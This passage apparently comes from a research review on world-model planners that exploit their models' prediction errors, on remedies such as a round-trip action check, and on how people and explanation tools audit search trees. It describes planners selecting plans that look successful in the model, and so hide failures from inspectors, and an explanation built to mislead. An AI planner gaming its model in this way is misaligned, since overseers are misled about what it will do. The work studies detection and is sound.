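None of these is reliable. The predicted final image of a failing plan was nearly always as close to the training data as a real image would be, so a person inspecting it would see an ordinary scene with the goal reached. The search selects plans that look successful, which removes the signs an auditor would look for.

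To see how the problem develops, the researchers executed 50 candidate plans from single rounds of the search on Wall. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of model error.

### The round-trip check

The remedy uses the actions in the plan, which a picture of the result leaves out. If the model's prediction is realistic, it should be possible to work out from the predicted states roughly which actions led from one to the next. Tian and colleagues call this a round-trip check, because it goes from actions to predicted states and back to actions:

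1. Train a small network on real data to estimate, from two consecutive states, the sum of the five actions between them.
2. During planning, let the world model predict the states for each candidate plan as usual.
3. Give each pair of consecutive predicted states to the small network, which estimates the sum of the actions between them.
4. Compare each estimate with the sum of the planned actions, square the difference, and average over the plan. This is the mismatch r.
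5. Add a penalty for the mismatch to the predicted cost, and rank the plans by the total.

The formula for the total is

total cost = predicted cost + β · (spread of predicted costs / spread of mismatches) · r

Each spread is a standard deviation over the current candidates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, say plan A has a predicted cost of 0.10 and a mismatch of 4, and plan B has a predicted cost of 0.30 and a mismatch of 0.1. If β is 1 and the spreads are 0.2 for cost and 2 for mismatch, each unit of mismatch adds 0.1 to the cost. The penalized cost is then 0.50 for plan A and 0.31 for plan B, so the planner switches from A to B.

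The check uses the sum of the actions because many different sequences of five actions lead from one state to the same next state. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, the network estimated the sum almost perfectly from the two states, but it estimated the individual actions no better than if it had always guessed their average.

On Wall, the check raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It didn't require retraining the world model and added 0.2–3.1% to planning time. With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 0.70 to 0.81, but on Wall it made little difference (0.89 instead of 0.88), because the published procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and the agent can recover with a second plan.

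However, the check brought no significant gain for the six planners with low adversarial rates, and five of them did slightly or considerably worse with it. JEPA-WM's success on PushT, which involves pushing a T-shaped block, fell from 0.67 to 0.52. The check also helped little on Reacher, where the effects of the arm's actions are not simply additive. An auditor should therefore run the four-step test before recommending the check. About 50 problems per task were enough to separate the same two groups among the ten combinations tested this way.

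### What carries over to search trees

Tian and colleagues tested planners that optimise whole sequences of actions. In a tree search, the policy prior and averaging give some protection against exploiting model errors. A program that chooses from a fixed list of actions also cannot produce an action that is too large.

Averaging gives less protection against model errors as a search gets longer. Suppose every line below an action is really worth 0.5, but the model rates one branch at 0.9. If 1 of the first 10 simulations goes through that branch, the action's average is 0.54. But the selection formula favours the branch with the higher value. If 90 of the first 100 simulations go through it, the average rises to 0.86.

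A tree that backs up the highest value has no such delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which one action ends the task with a reward of 0, and the other leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. If there are ten further actions and the planner samples each once, the highest sample is about 1.44 on average, so the worse choice looks much better. The mean of the ten samples would be about −0.1.

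In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty*, Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2023) also found direct evidence that differences between the model and the real environment can make ordinary tree search perform much worse. The decline that Guei and colleagues saw in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after thousands of simulations is consistent with this explanation, although they did not establish the cause. However, the adversarial rates measured for CEM and MPPI can't be used to estimate how often a particular tree search will fail.

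An auditor can easily adapt the same test by saving the tree after 10, 50, 200 and 800 simulations, applying the decision rule to each copy, and executing each chosen action from the same simulator state before letting the agent continue normally. The auditor then counts the decisions where an earlier tree led to success and the final one did not. The auditor can also execute the principal variation from each copy. If its predicted value keeps rising while its actual return falls, the longer search is exploiting errors in the model.

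### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a better model could rule this out. It defines exploitation by comparing two policies, π and π′. Let J(π) be a policy's expected total reward in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) its expected total reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

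In other words, the model prefers the policy that is really worse.

A small error can do this. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per trip and can take either of two routes. The left route is always safe, while the right route has a 1% chance per trip of permanently damaging the robot, after which it earns nothing. The model swaps the two routes, so each of its one-step probabilities is off by only one percentage point. The result depends on the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead matter under a discount factor of γ.

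| Effective horizon | Always left, real value | Always left, in the model | Always right, real value | Always right, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 91 | 1,000 |

The ranking is reversed at every horizon, but the loss from the mistake grows from less than a tenth of the total to more than nine tenths.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. Two models that rank the policies in such a set differently must put at least one pair in opposite orders, unless one of the models gives every policy the same value. The proof depends on which small changes to a policy raise its value. If some change raises the real value and lowers the model's value, the policies before and after that change are a reversed pair.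 If no such change exists, the two models must rank all the policies the same way.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that if two models rank policies differently, they must rank at least one pair in opposite orders. It doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether a planner would find it. But it also applies to sets containing only nearly optimal policies, so training the agent well does not remove the problem. A model may well rank a short, fixed list of plans correctly, but the paper identifies no simple condition that guarantees this.

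### How far ahead a planner can safely look

A more practical result allows small reversals. The model is safe up to a tolerance ε if no two policies are reversed by more than ε in both the real environment and the model. Let δ be the model's largest one-step error, meaning the most probability it ever puts on the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the model is safe whenever the effective horizon is at most

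H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 point, this gives:

| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 |

A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). For the planner to search ten times as far ahead, the developers would have to make its model a hundred times as accurate.

The guarantee depends on the worst error for any state and action, including those the agent never meets. A single door that the model wrongly predicts to be open makes δ equal to 1. The bound can also be much larger than the actual reversal. In the paper's four worked examples, it allowed for reversals of 5.6 to 8.8 points, while the actual ones were 0, 0, 0.66 and 4.35. Few auditors will be able to measure δ for a robot or a web agent, so the formula is more useful for showing why long plans need very accurate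 models than for certifying a particular tree.

### Grasps that never happened

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a neural network called RP1 to improve plans step by step. RP1 runs only 9 simulated plans per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM, but it still exploited the world model's errors because training had already optimised it against that model. In the Cube task failures they examined, the model, LeWM, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it, an error that a better search cannot correct.

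The researchers repaired the model by running RP1 in the simulator, adding the results to the model's training data, then retraining the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another model, PLDM. These figures understate the improvement, since doing nothing counts as success on 56% of the problems. On the others, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWM and from 66.6% to 84.8% with PLDM. Missed grasps that the model predicted would succeed became much less common, but the researchers don't know when the planner will start exploiting the model's errors again.

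Crosby and colleagues saw similar errors with a thin wine bottle. Their model sometimes predicted a grasp that the robot had not achieved, and the robot tipped the bottle over. With the planner, success fell by one percentage point on that task and rose on the other nine.

Someone reviewing the plan on a display could mistakenly approve an imagined grasp of this kind because the rest of the sequence makes sense. The arm lowers, the gripper closes and the cube rises. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to notice that the gripper closed slightly too early, which a blurry decoded picture may not show.

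### Separating search failures from scoring failures

A planner can fail because it exploited errors in its model or because it never tried a good plan. Jia and colleagues distinguish these cases by taking a sequence of actions already known to work, such as a recorded demonstration, and scoring it with the planner's own predicted cost. If it scores better than every candidate the planner recorded, they classify the case as a search failure, since the planner would have chosen the known solution if it had tried it. Otherwise they classify it as a scoring failure, since the model rated an alternative at least as highly.

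On new PushT problems, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. The cost function was sound there, since it ranked a successful plan above a failed one for the same task in 98% of comparisons when the researchers computed it from real outcomes. That fell to 25%, worse than guessing, when they used predicted outcomes.

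The distinction matters for anyone tempted to fix a planner with more computing. A four times larger search raised the number of PushT problems solved with DINO-WM from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number solved fell from 45 to 43. (With JEPA-WM it rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

The type of failure also depends on the model. When Jia and colleagues kept the PushT tasks and planner the same but stored DINO-WM's prediction network at lower numerical precision, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% to 80% at 6 bits and to 100% at 3 bits. An auditor should therefore repeat the test after compressing or updating the model.

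In Jia and colleagues' study, 19 of 25 failures on Wall were search failures. This can be consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that the planner exploited its model there, because the model may rate a failing plan above an earlier plan that worked and still rate the known solution above both. The planners' success rates also differed, at 39 of 64 problems in Jia and colleagues' study and 58 of 148 in Tian and colleagues', so the results are not directly comparable.

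### Using the model to judge plans instead of inventing them

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that improves its actions by following the model's gradient, which indicates how to change each action to lower the predicted cost. At 720 points in a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling.

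The same model was better at comparing plans than at producing them. The researchers took eight plans from each of three sources, executed them from the same simulator states, and checked how well the model had ranked them. With eight plans, guessing would pick the best 12.5% of the time. Optimism is the amount by which the model underestimated the true error.

| Source of the plans | Model picks the best | Average optimism | True error of the model's pick |
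|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | 12.0% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 27.0% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose plans for the goal | 22.0% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model could not rank plans that the search had optimised against it, but its rankings of other plans were useful. The recorded actions led to worse results because the researchers had not selected them for the current goal.

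CriticJEPA therefore lets a network propose plans and uses the model to choose among them. On the maze task, executing a single proposal succeeded 44.7% of the time, and choosing among many raised this to 78.7%. Adding five small gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, raised it to 89.1%. The original planner succeeded 67.6% of the time and used 26 times as much computing. In a separate test on one of the models, success peaked at 94.7% after two steps and fell to 90.7% after twenty.

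This improves predictive accuracy but can reduce how much the search contributes. On the Cube task, a single proposal solved every problem without any comparison. A tree of alternatives would have had accurate numbers there, but the proposal network would already have determined the choice.

### What the remedies do to the tree

Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on the same 148 Wall problems, which makes them easy to compare.

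| Remedy | Final success | Effect on the recorded search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | None |
| Three times as many candidates | 0.45 | More plans for errors to select from |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 0.52 | Unusual actions are missing |
| Stop at the best round | 0.56 | Less selection for errors |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 0.61 | A penalty affects the choice |
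| Round-trip check | 0.76 | A penalty affects the choice |
| Further training on corrected data | 0.82 | Predictions change, but the rule does not |

Limiting the actions worked less well on the other tasks. It lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, the adversarial rate was still 16%, because the planner could combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately to make the same predictions. Where they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. Suppose five models give plan A an average value of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.26, and plan B an average of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the planner subtracts the standard deviation from each average, it chooses B. A display that lists only 0.70 and 0.64 would be unfaithful because it omits this penalty, like the display of the delivery robot whose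 software secretly penalised using the motors. If the tree also shows the standard deviations, it is more informative than one built with a single model, since each value has an error bar. But models trained on the same faulty data can make the same mistake, and a planner that avoids disagreement will tend to find the cases where they do.

Penalizing uncertainty inside the tree changes what visit counts mean. Kohankhaki and colleagues estimate how unreliable the model is for each transition and use the estimate in all four steps of a simulation to steer the search towards more certain transitions. They found that this strongly improved results when the model had errors. But visit counts then reflect both how good an action looks and how well the model can predict its outcome. An action with few visits may be a good one with an uncertain outcome, so an explanation that calls it inferior could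 be wrong. The display should therefore show value and uncertainty separately.

Staying near the training data has a similar drawback. The search's predictions are more trustworthy, but it contains few real alternatives to what the robot would have done without it. Crosby and colleagues base their candidates on the robot's usual action and vary them in patterns found in recorded actions. Success on four tasks was 4.7 percentage points lower when they used generic smooth variations instead. They note that their method reduces exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it.

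Stopping early requires the least computation of the remedies, and it leaves the decision rule unchanged. It is hard to choose when to stop, because the predicted cost doesn't show when the planner has started exploiting errors in its model. Developers have to execute plans on separate problems to find a good stopping point, which may differ between tasks. On TwoRoom, the stopping point chosen this way brought no gain.

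Repairing the model is the best way to keep the tree faithful, because it corrects the predictions themselves and the display needs no extra term. This is usually done by collecting more data where the model is wrong, as Sommer and Schilling did. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) instead propose asking people which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. Training then makes the chosen sequence more likely under the model. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which sequence is better might choose one where a robot reaches its goal sooner by passing through a wall.

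RENEW concentrates the questions on situations where the models in an ensemble make different predictions. In small mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, or to 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. A program with access to the true rules answered in place of people, and the researchers measured prediction accuracy rather than a planner's success. A planner can exploit even one remaining error, so an auditor should rerun the execution test on the repaired model.

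## Reading the tree: what people find and what explanation tools add

Finding most prediction errors takes a simulator, but some are so obvious that a person can spot them by reading the tree. Lam and colleagues tried this with their Tug of War agent. In the game, each player has a base in each of two lanes and buys buildings that produce troops. The troops march down their lane and fight without further orders, and a player wins by destroying either enemy base. Each state in the agent's tree lists the buildings, the health of the bases, and the number of troops in each part of each lane, so a reader can check it against the rules.

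The readers were three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers. They worked together for about four hours, using the display that opens on the principal variation. They studied 13 games the agent had lost, expecting that errors had contributed to the losses. Early decisions told them little because nearly every action had the same estimated chance of winning. They had more success with decisions just before a sudden drop in that estimate, and with decisions where the estimates differed sharply between actions. They found several kinds of error:

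- A base regained health from one predicted state to the next, which the rules don't allow.
- The opponent had two immortals, the most expensive type of troop, but no building that could produce them.
- In two branches, both players built only in the top lane, yet the model predicted different numbers of troops in the bottom lane.
- The agent's own base had almost no health left, so the game should have been over. The model predicted another round anyway, and the evaluation function gave the agent some chance of winning it.
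- Two nearly identical lines led to nearly identical states, but the agent expected to win in the top lane in one and in the bottom lane in the other.

The error about the finished game could easily affect a decision, because minimax carries the impossible state's value back to the root, where it can make a losing line rank above a better one.

The team also wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for rising base health. In four of the games, the agent had predicted a rise, sometimes of more than 10%, at the decision just before it lost.

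The study shows that people can find errors in single steps of a tree, even when the chosen action looks reasonable. But these five people had built the system, so we can't tell whether outsiders would have found the errors. No comparison group looked for flaws without the tree, so we also can't tell how much the tree helped. The five studied only lost games, so the same errors may be just as common in games the agent wins.

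Nor did they test whether any of the flaws changed an action. An auditor could test this by capping the predicted health at its previous level, recomputing everything below that state and applying minimax again. If the agent still picks the same action, the flaw is real but doesn't explain that decision.

### Turning a flaw into a rule

Once someone has found one impossible prediction, software can search for others like it. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, built a tool for this by adapting CHECKLIST, a method for testing language software. The tool stores the agent's trees in a database. The user writes a rule describing something that should never or rarely happen, and the tool counts the violations at each decision and highlights them in the tree.

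| Type of rule | What it examines | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| State | One predicted state | Troops are present, but no building could have produced them |
| Transition | A state and the one predicted to follow it | A base gains health |
| Symmetry | A prediction and its mirror image | Swapping the two lanes changes the chance of winning |

For symmetry rules, the tool swaps the lanes or the players in a recorded state, runs the agent's networks on the result and compares the two predictions.

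The developers first tried the tool on one game lost by an agent that usually wins 80–90% of its games. The game had 29 decisions and, by their count, 103,520 predicted transitions. The health of the opponent's top base rose in 26,540 of these, and the health of the agent's own top base rose in 2,403. The paper also gives a maximum of 1,227 transitions per tree, which would allow only about 35,600 in 29 trees, so the share of faulty transitions is uncertain. Immortals appeared without a building in 663 predicted states, 611 of them in the tree for the agent's last decision. The same error occurred only twice for banelings, a cheaper troop. The developers suspect that the model's training data included too few immortals, since the agent rarely buys them.

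These counts don't measure how much harm the errors do. If the model adds the same amount of health to the opponent's base in every branch, the ranking of the actions may not change, but one error in the principal variation can decide the move. An auditor could start by looking for violations on the paths to the roughly 125 leaves that are enough to prove this agent's choice.

Lam and colleagues then gave the tool to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. Each had two hours, including a half-hour tutorial. Together they wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged that 98 were sound, meaning that any violation is an error, and that 12 were usually true, so a violation is worth investigating. They judged the other 16 to be wrong.

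More than half of the 110 usable rules were about cause and effect, and about two thirds were new rather than variations on the examples provided. The agent violated one student's rule that if its base in the top lane has no health, its chance of winning in that lane should be zero.

About one rule in eight was wrong, so an auditor should first test each rule on recordings of real games. If a real game breaks a rule, the error is in the rule, not the agent.

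Software can apply rules to every branch, including those nobody would open, but rules catch only predictions that break them. If the model predicts that a base will lose 200 points of health and it loses 900, the prediction is badly wrong but breaks no rule. The method also requires states with readable quantities, so it doesn't work on MuZero's hidden states.

### What people without AI training find

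The same group at Oregon State University also studied people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), 22 students watched the Tug of War agent play and then assessed its decisions. Some could explore its search tree, while the others saw only the actions at the root and their values, as if the agent had not planned ahead.

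The students with the tree made 48 observations, inferences and bug reports based on the explanation, compared with 20 from the students without it. Nine of the 48 were bug reports, compared with four of the 20. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison. In all four of their bug reports, the students without the tree disagreed with the agent's strategy, for example by complaining that it had left money unspent. Some students with the tree compared a predicted state with what happened next and pointed out that the prediction was wrong, a criticism that only the tree made possible.

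However, many students barely used the tree. Of the 21 whose screen recordings survived, 10 only moved or zoomed the default view, including five of the students who could have looked further ahead. These 10 got their explanation only from the branches that the designers chose to show first.

Dodge and colleagues had earlier shown printed trees to 11 other students. Several became convinced that the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying the opponent's bottom base. The agent searched only two rounds ahead, so its tree could not have contained a plan that long.

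Students in both studies followed a routine adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews. They predicted what the agent would do, watched what it did, explained why, and suggested improvements. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested in a controlled experiment whether this routine helps people find errors. They asked 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no AI training to find problems in the trees for two decisions. The trees contained ten known bugs. Everybody saw the same trees, but only 33 followed the routine.

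| | With the routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the known bugs found) | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (share of reports that identified a bug) | 18% | 12% |

The researchers gave half the credit for locating a bug and half for describing it, with no extra credit for reporting it twice. The routine clearly helped, but the people who followed it also spent more time on the task.

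Both groups missed most of the bugs, even though the researchers had made them easier to find. The display showed only 5 of the 20 actions at the root, and the researchers made sure every bug was visible. All ten bugs came from the agent's real errors, but people in a trial run had rarely noticed such errors, so the researchers exaggerated nine of them. In one state, for example, four buildings had apparently produced 21 marines.

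A reader's failure to find anything wrong is therefore little evidence that a tree is sound. If each of the ten bugs had an independent 8% chance of being found, a person who looked at all ten would find none 43% of the time. With a 23% chance for each bug, they would still find none 7% of the time.

### Tools that put the tree into words

Many people don't explore a tree on their own, so several researchers have built tools that answer questions about Monte Carlo tree search in ordinary language. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) describes an early one for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. The user can ask why the program recommends one move or doesn't recommend another, and can step through the tree to ask the same questions about later positions.

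*Explainable Search* (Sironi, Wilbik and Winands, 2023) compares explanations of moves in SameGame, a puzzle about removing groups of coloured blocks. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues) describes a tool for transport dispatchers who want to know why a planner assigned a passenger to a particular vehicle. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs on a platform with more than 1,400 games and uses no game-specific knowledge. Lu and colleagues use a language model to answer why, why-not and what-if questions.

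| Tool | How the explanation relates to the tree | What words it | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier and Kaisers | Computed from it | Templates | None beyond examples |
| Sironi and colleagues | Computed from it and from the positions in it | Templates | None; 22 people rated the explanations |
| An and colleagues | Checked against it, node by node | Templates | The check itself; 82 people rated the explanations |
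| Kowalski and colleagues | Computed from it and from extra search statistics | Rules and templates | None beyond examples |
| Lu and colleagues | Worded from its recorded statistics, with no check of the finished text | A language model | A check that 21 answers mention the key facts |

The transport tool has the strongest link to the tree. If a dispatcher asks whether a passenger will arrive late, the tool turns the question into a formula:

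AG (estimated arrival time ≤ requested time + allowed delay)

"AG" means the condition must hold in every state on every path from the root. The tool tests the condition at each node, records how late the passenger is wherever the condition fails, and inserts the totals into a prewritten text.

The numbers are then as accurate as the tree, but the wording can still mislead. In the tool's sample answer, the expected delay averages about 23 minutes, and the vehicle misses the requested time in about 10% of cases. The 23 minutes is the average for the late cases only, and counting the other cases as no delay brings it down to about 2.3 minutes. The 10% is a share of the tree's nodes. Because the search adds more nodes where the results look good, that share isn't necessarily the passenger's chance of being late.

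If a dispatcher asks about a vehicle that the search barely considered, the tool runs more simulations from that branch before answering. Lu and colleagues do the same. This gives the user better information about the alternative, but the new simulations ran after the decision, so they can't have been a reason for it. A faithful answer would give the original results and the new ones separately.

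An and colleagues asked 82 people to rate the tool's explanations in five scenarios. People preferred the explanations to a map and to a picture of the tree, and thought they were more helpful for judging how reliable the planner was. The researchers did not test whether people could tell a reliable plan from an unreliable one.

The SameGame study gives a good reason to distrust such ratings. Its 22 respondents, mostly AI experts who were new to the game, rated nine types of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations based on search statistics, such as the best score found, averaged 2.5 for usefulness, while those describing the board, such as the size of the coloured groups, averaged 3.8. But the search compares moves by their scores, and group sizes affect it only indirectly, because its simulations are designed to build large groups. The respondents therefore preferred the explanations further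 from the actual calculation.

Sironi and colleagues also included a deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for the rejected one. It scored 3.45 for usefulness, well above every explanation based on statistics alone. The researchers suspect people took its length as a sign of completeness and didn't check whether the reasons made sense. The study used a different board for each type of explanation, so small differences between the scores mean little, but the deceptive one should have scored close to 1.

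Kowalski and colleagues do better at disclosing the decision rule. Some versions of their program also track how well a move does when played later in a simulation, and use this to guide the search. In one Gomoku position, the program chose a move with an estimated 54.9% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, including one at 100%. A reader learns from the explanation that the program did not choose on the basis of that estimate, and which other statistic influenced the choice. An auditor who saw only the estimates would have thought the program had broken its own rule.

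The same explanation describes 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins, yet calls the position balanced. The search ran 4,671 simulations and used 1,111 of them on the chosen move, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the others. Many of the apparent wins probably rest on very few simulations. Baier and Kaisers reduce this problem by using confidence intervals to choose the wording, so a move can be described as "definitely worse", "probably worse" or possibly equal.

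A language model can also introduce its own errors. Lu and colleagues tested their system on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. The system correctly identified the action a question was about in 15 of 21 cases. The researchers then checked whether each answer mentioned the agent's choice, the action in the question and the risks, and 15 of the 21 did.

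An answer can pass this check and still be wrong. In their sample answer, the risk of moving down is 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The answer gives lower risk as one reason the agent moved left, but the risk of moving left was 58.4%, which is lower than only the second figure. A short program could catch such errors by checking every number in an answer against the log and rejecting any comparison that the logged numbers don't support.

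### A true sentence that misleads

Even if every number in an explanation is right, it can give the wrong impression of why the agent acted. Suppose the delivery robot runs 50 simulations and takes the most visited action. Its policy prior is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, c is 1.25, and unvisited actions start at zero. Every simulation to the left returns 0.62, and every simulation to the right returns 0.60. A tool could then produce this explanation:

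"The robot went left. The search tested left 46 times and right 4 times, and left had the better chance of arriving on time, 62% against 60%."

All of this is true. Most readers would conclude that the robot had compared the two corridors and picked the slightly better one.

Under the selection formula, nothing the search found in the right corridor could have changed the robot's choice. Until the search tries that corridor, its score is only its exploration bonus, 1.25 × 0.1 × √N, which first exceeds the left corridor's score after 41 simulations (0.800 against 0.792). The right corridor can therefore get at most 9 of the 50 visits, so the robot would have gone left even if the right corridor had been certain to get it there on time. A much lower value for the left corridor could have changed the choice.

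None of the five tools reports a policy prior as evidence, and the simpler forms of tree search don't have one. A tool for an agent like AlphaZero would need to report it. In this example, an accurate explanation would add that the network favoured left by 0.9 to 0.1 before the search, and that the search was too short for any result on the right to change the decision.

### How much reading can do

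People can check a single step of a tree without understanding the whole search, and this is the best argument for showing it to them. A reader who knows that a base in Tug of War can't heal can spot a prediction that it will, without being good at the game. This also works when the agent is stronger than any human, because the reader doesn't need to know the best move to recognise an impossible prediction.

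The argument against relying on the tree is that people read only a small part of it, usually beginning with the principal variation, the line most likely to be overrated. A tree with thousands of branches may look like thorough evidence even to someone who has opened only a few. None of these studies measured whether reading a tree makes people too confident in an agent, but the low recall and the rating of the deceptive explanation suggest that this is a real risk. To test it, researchers would have to ask people how much they trust the agent before and after reading, and compare the answers with how well the agent performs.

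People seem to be better at thinking of checks than at carrying them out. Seven students wrote 98 sound rules in about ten hours of combined work, while 65 gamers found less than a quarter of ten exaggerated bugs. The comparison isn't fair, because the students knew more about AI and had a different task, but it suggests that people could read a few trees closely to discover what kinds of error occur, and software could then search all the trees for those errors.

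Where people have to read trees themselves, an auditor can estimate how many errors they miss by planting some. Suppose the auditor plants 20 errors, and the reviewers find 4 of them along with 3 real ones. They found a fifth of the planted errors, so there are probably about 15 real ones, 12 of them undiscovered. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and it will be too high if the planted errors are harder to spot than the real ones, or too low if they are easier.
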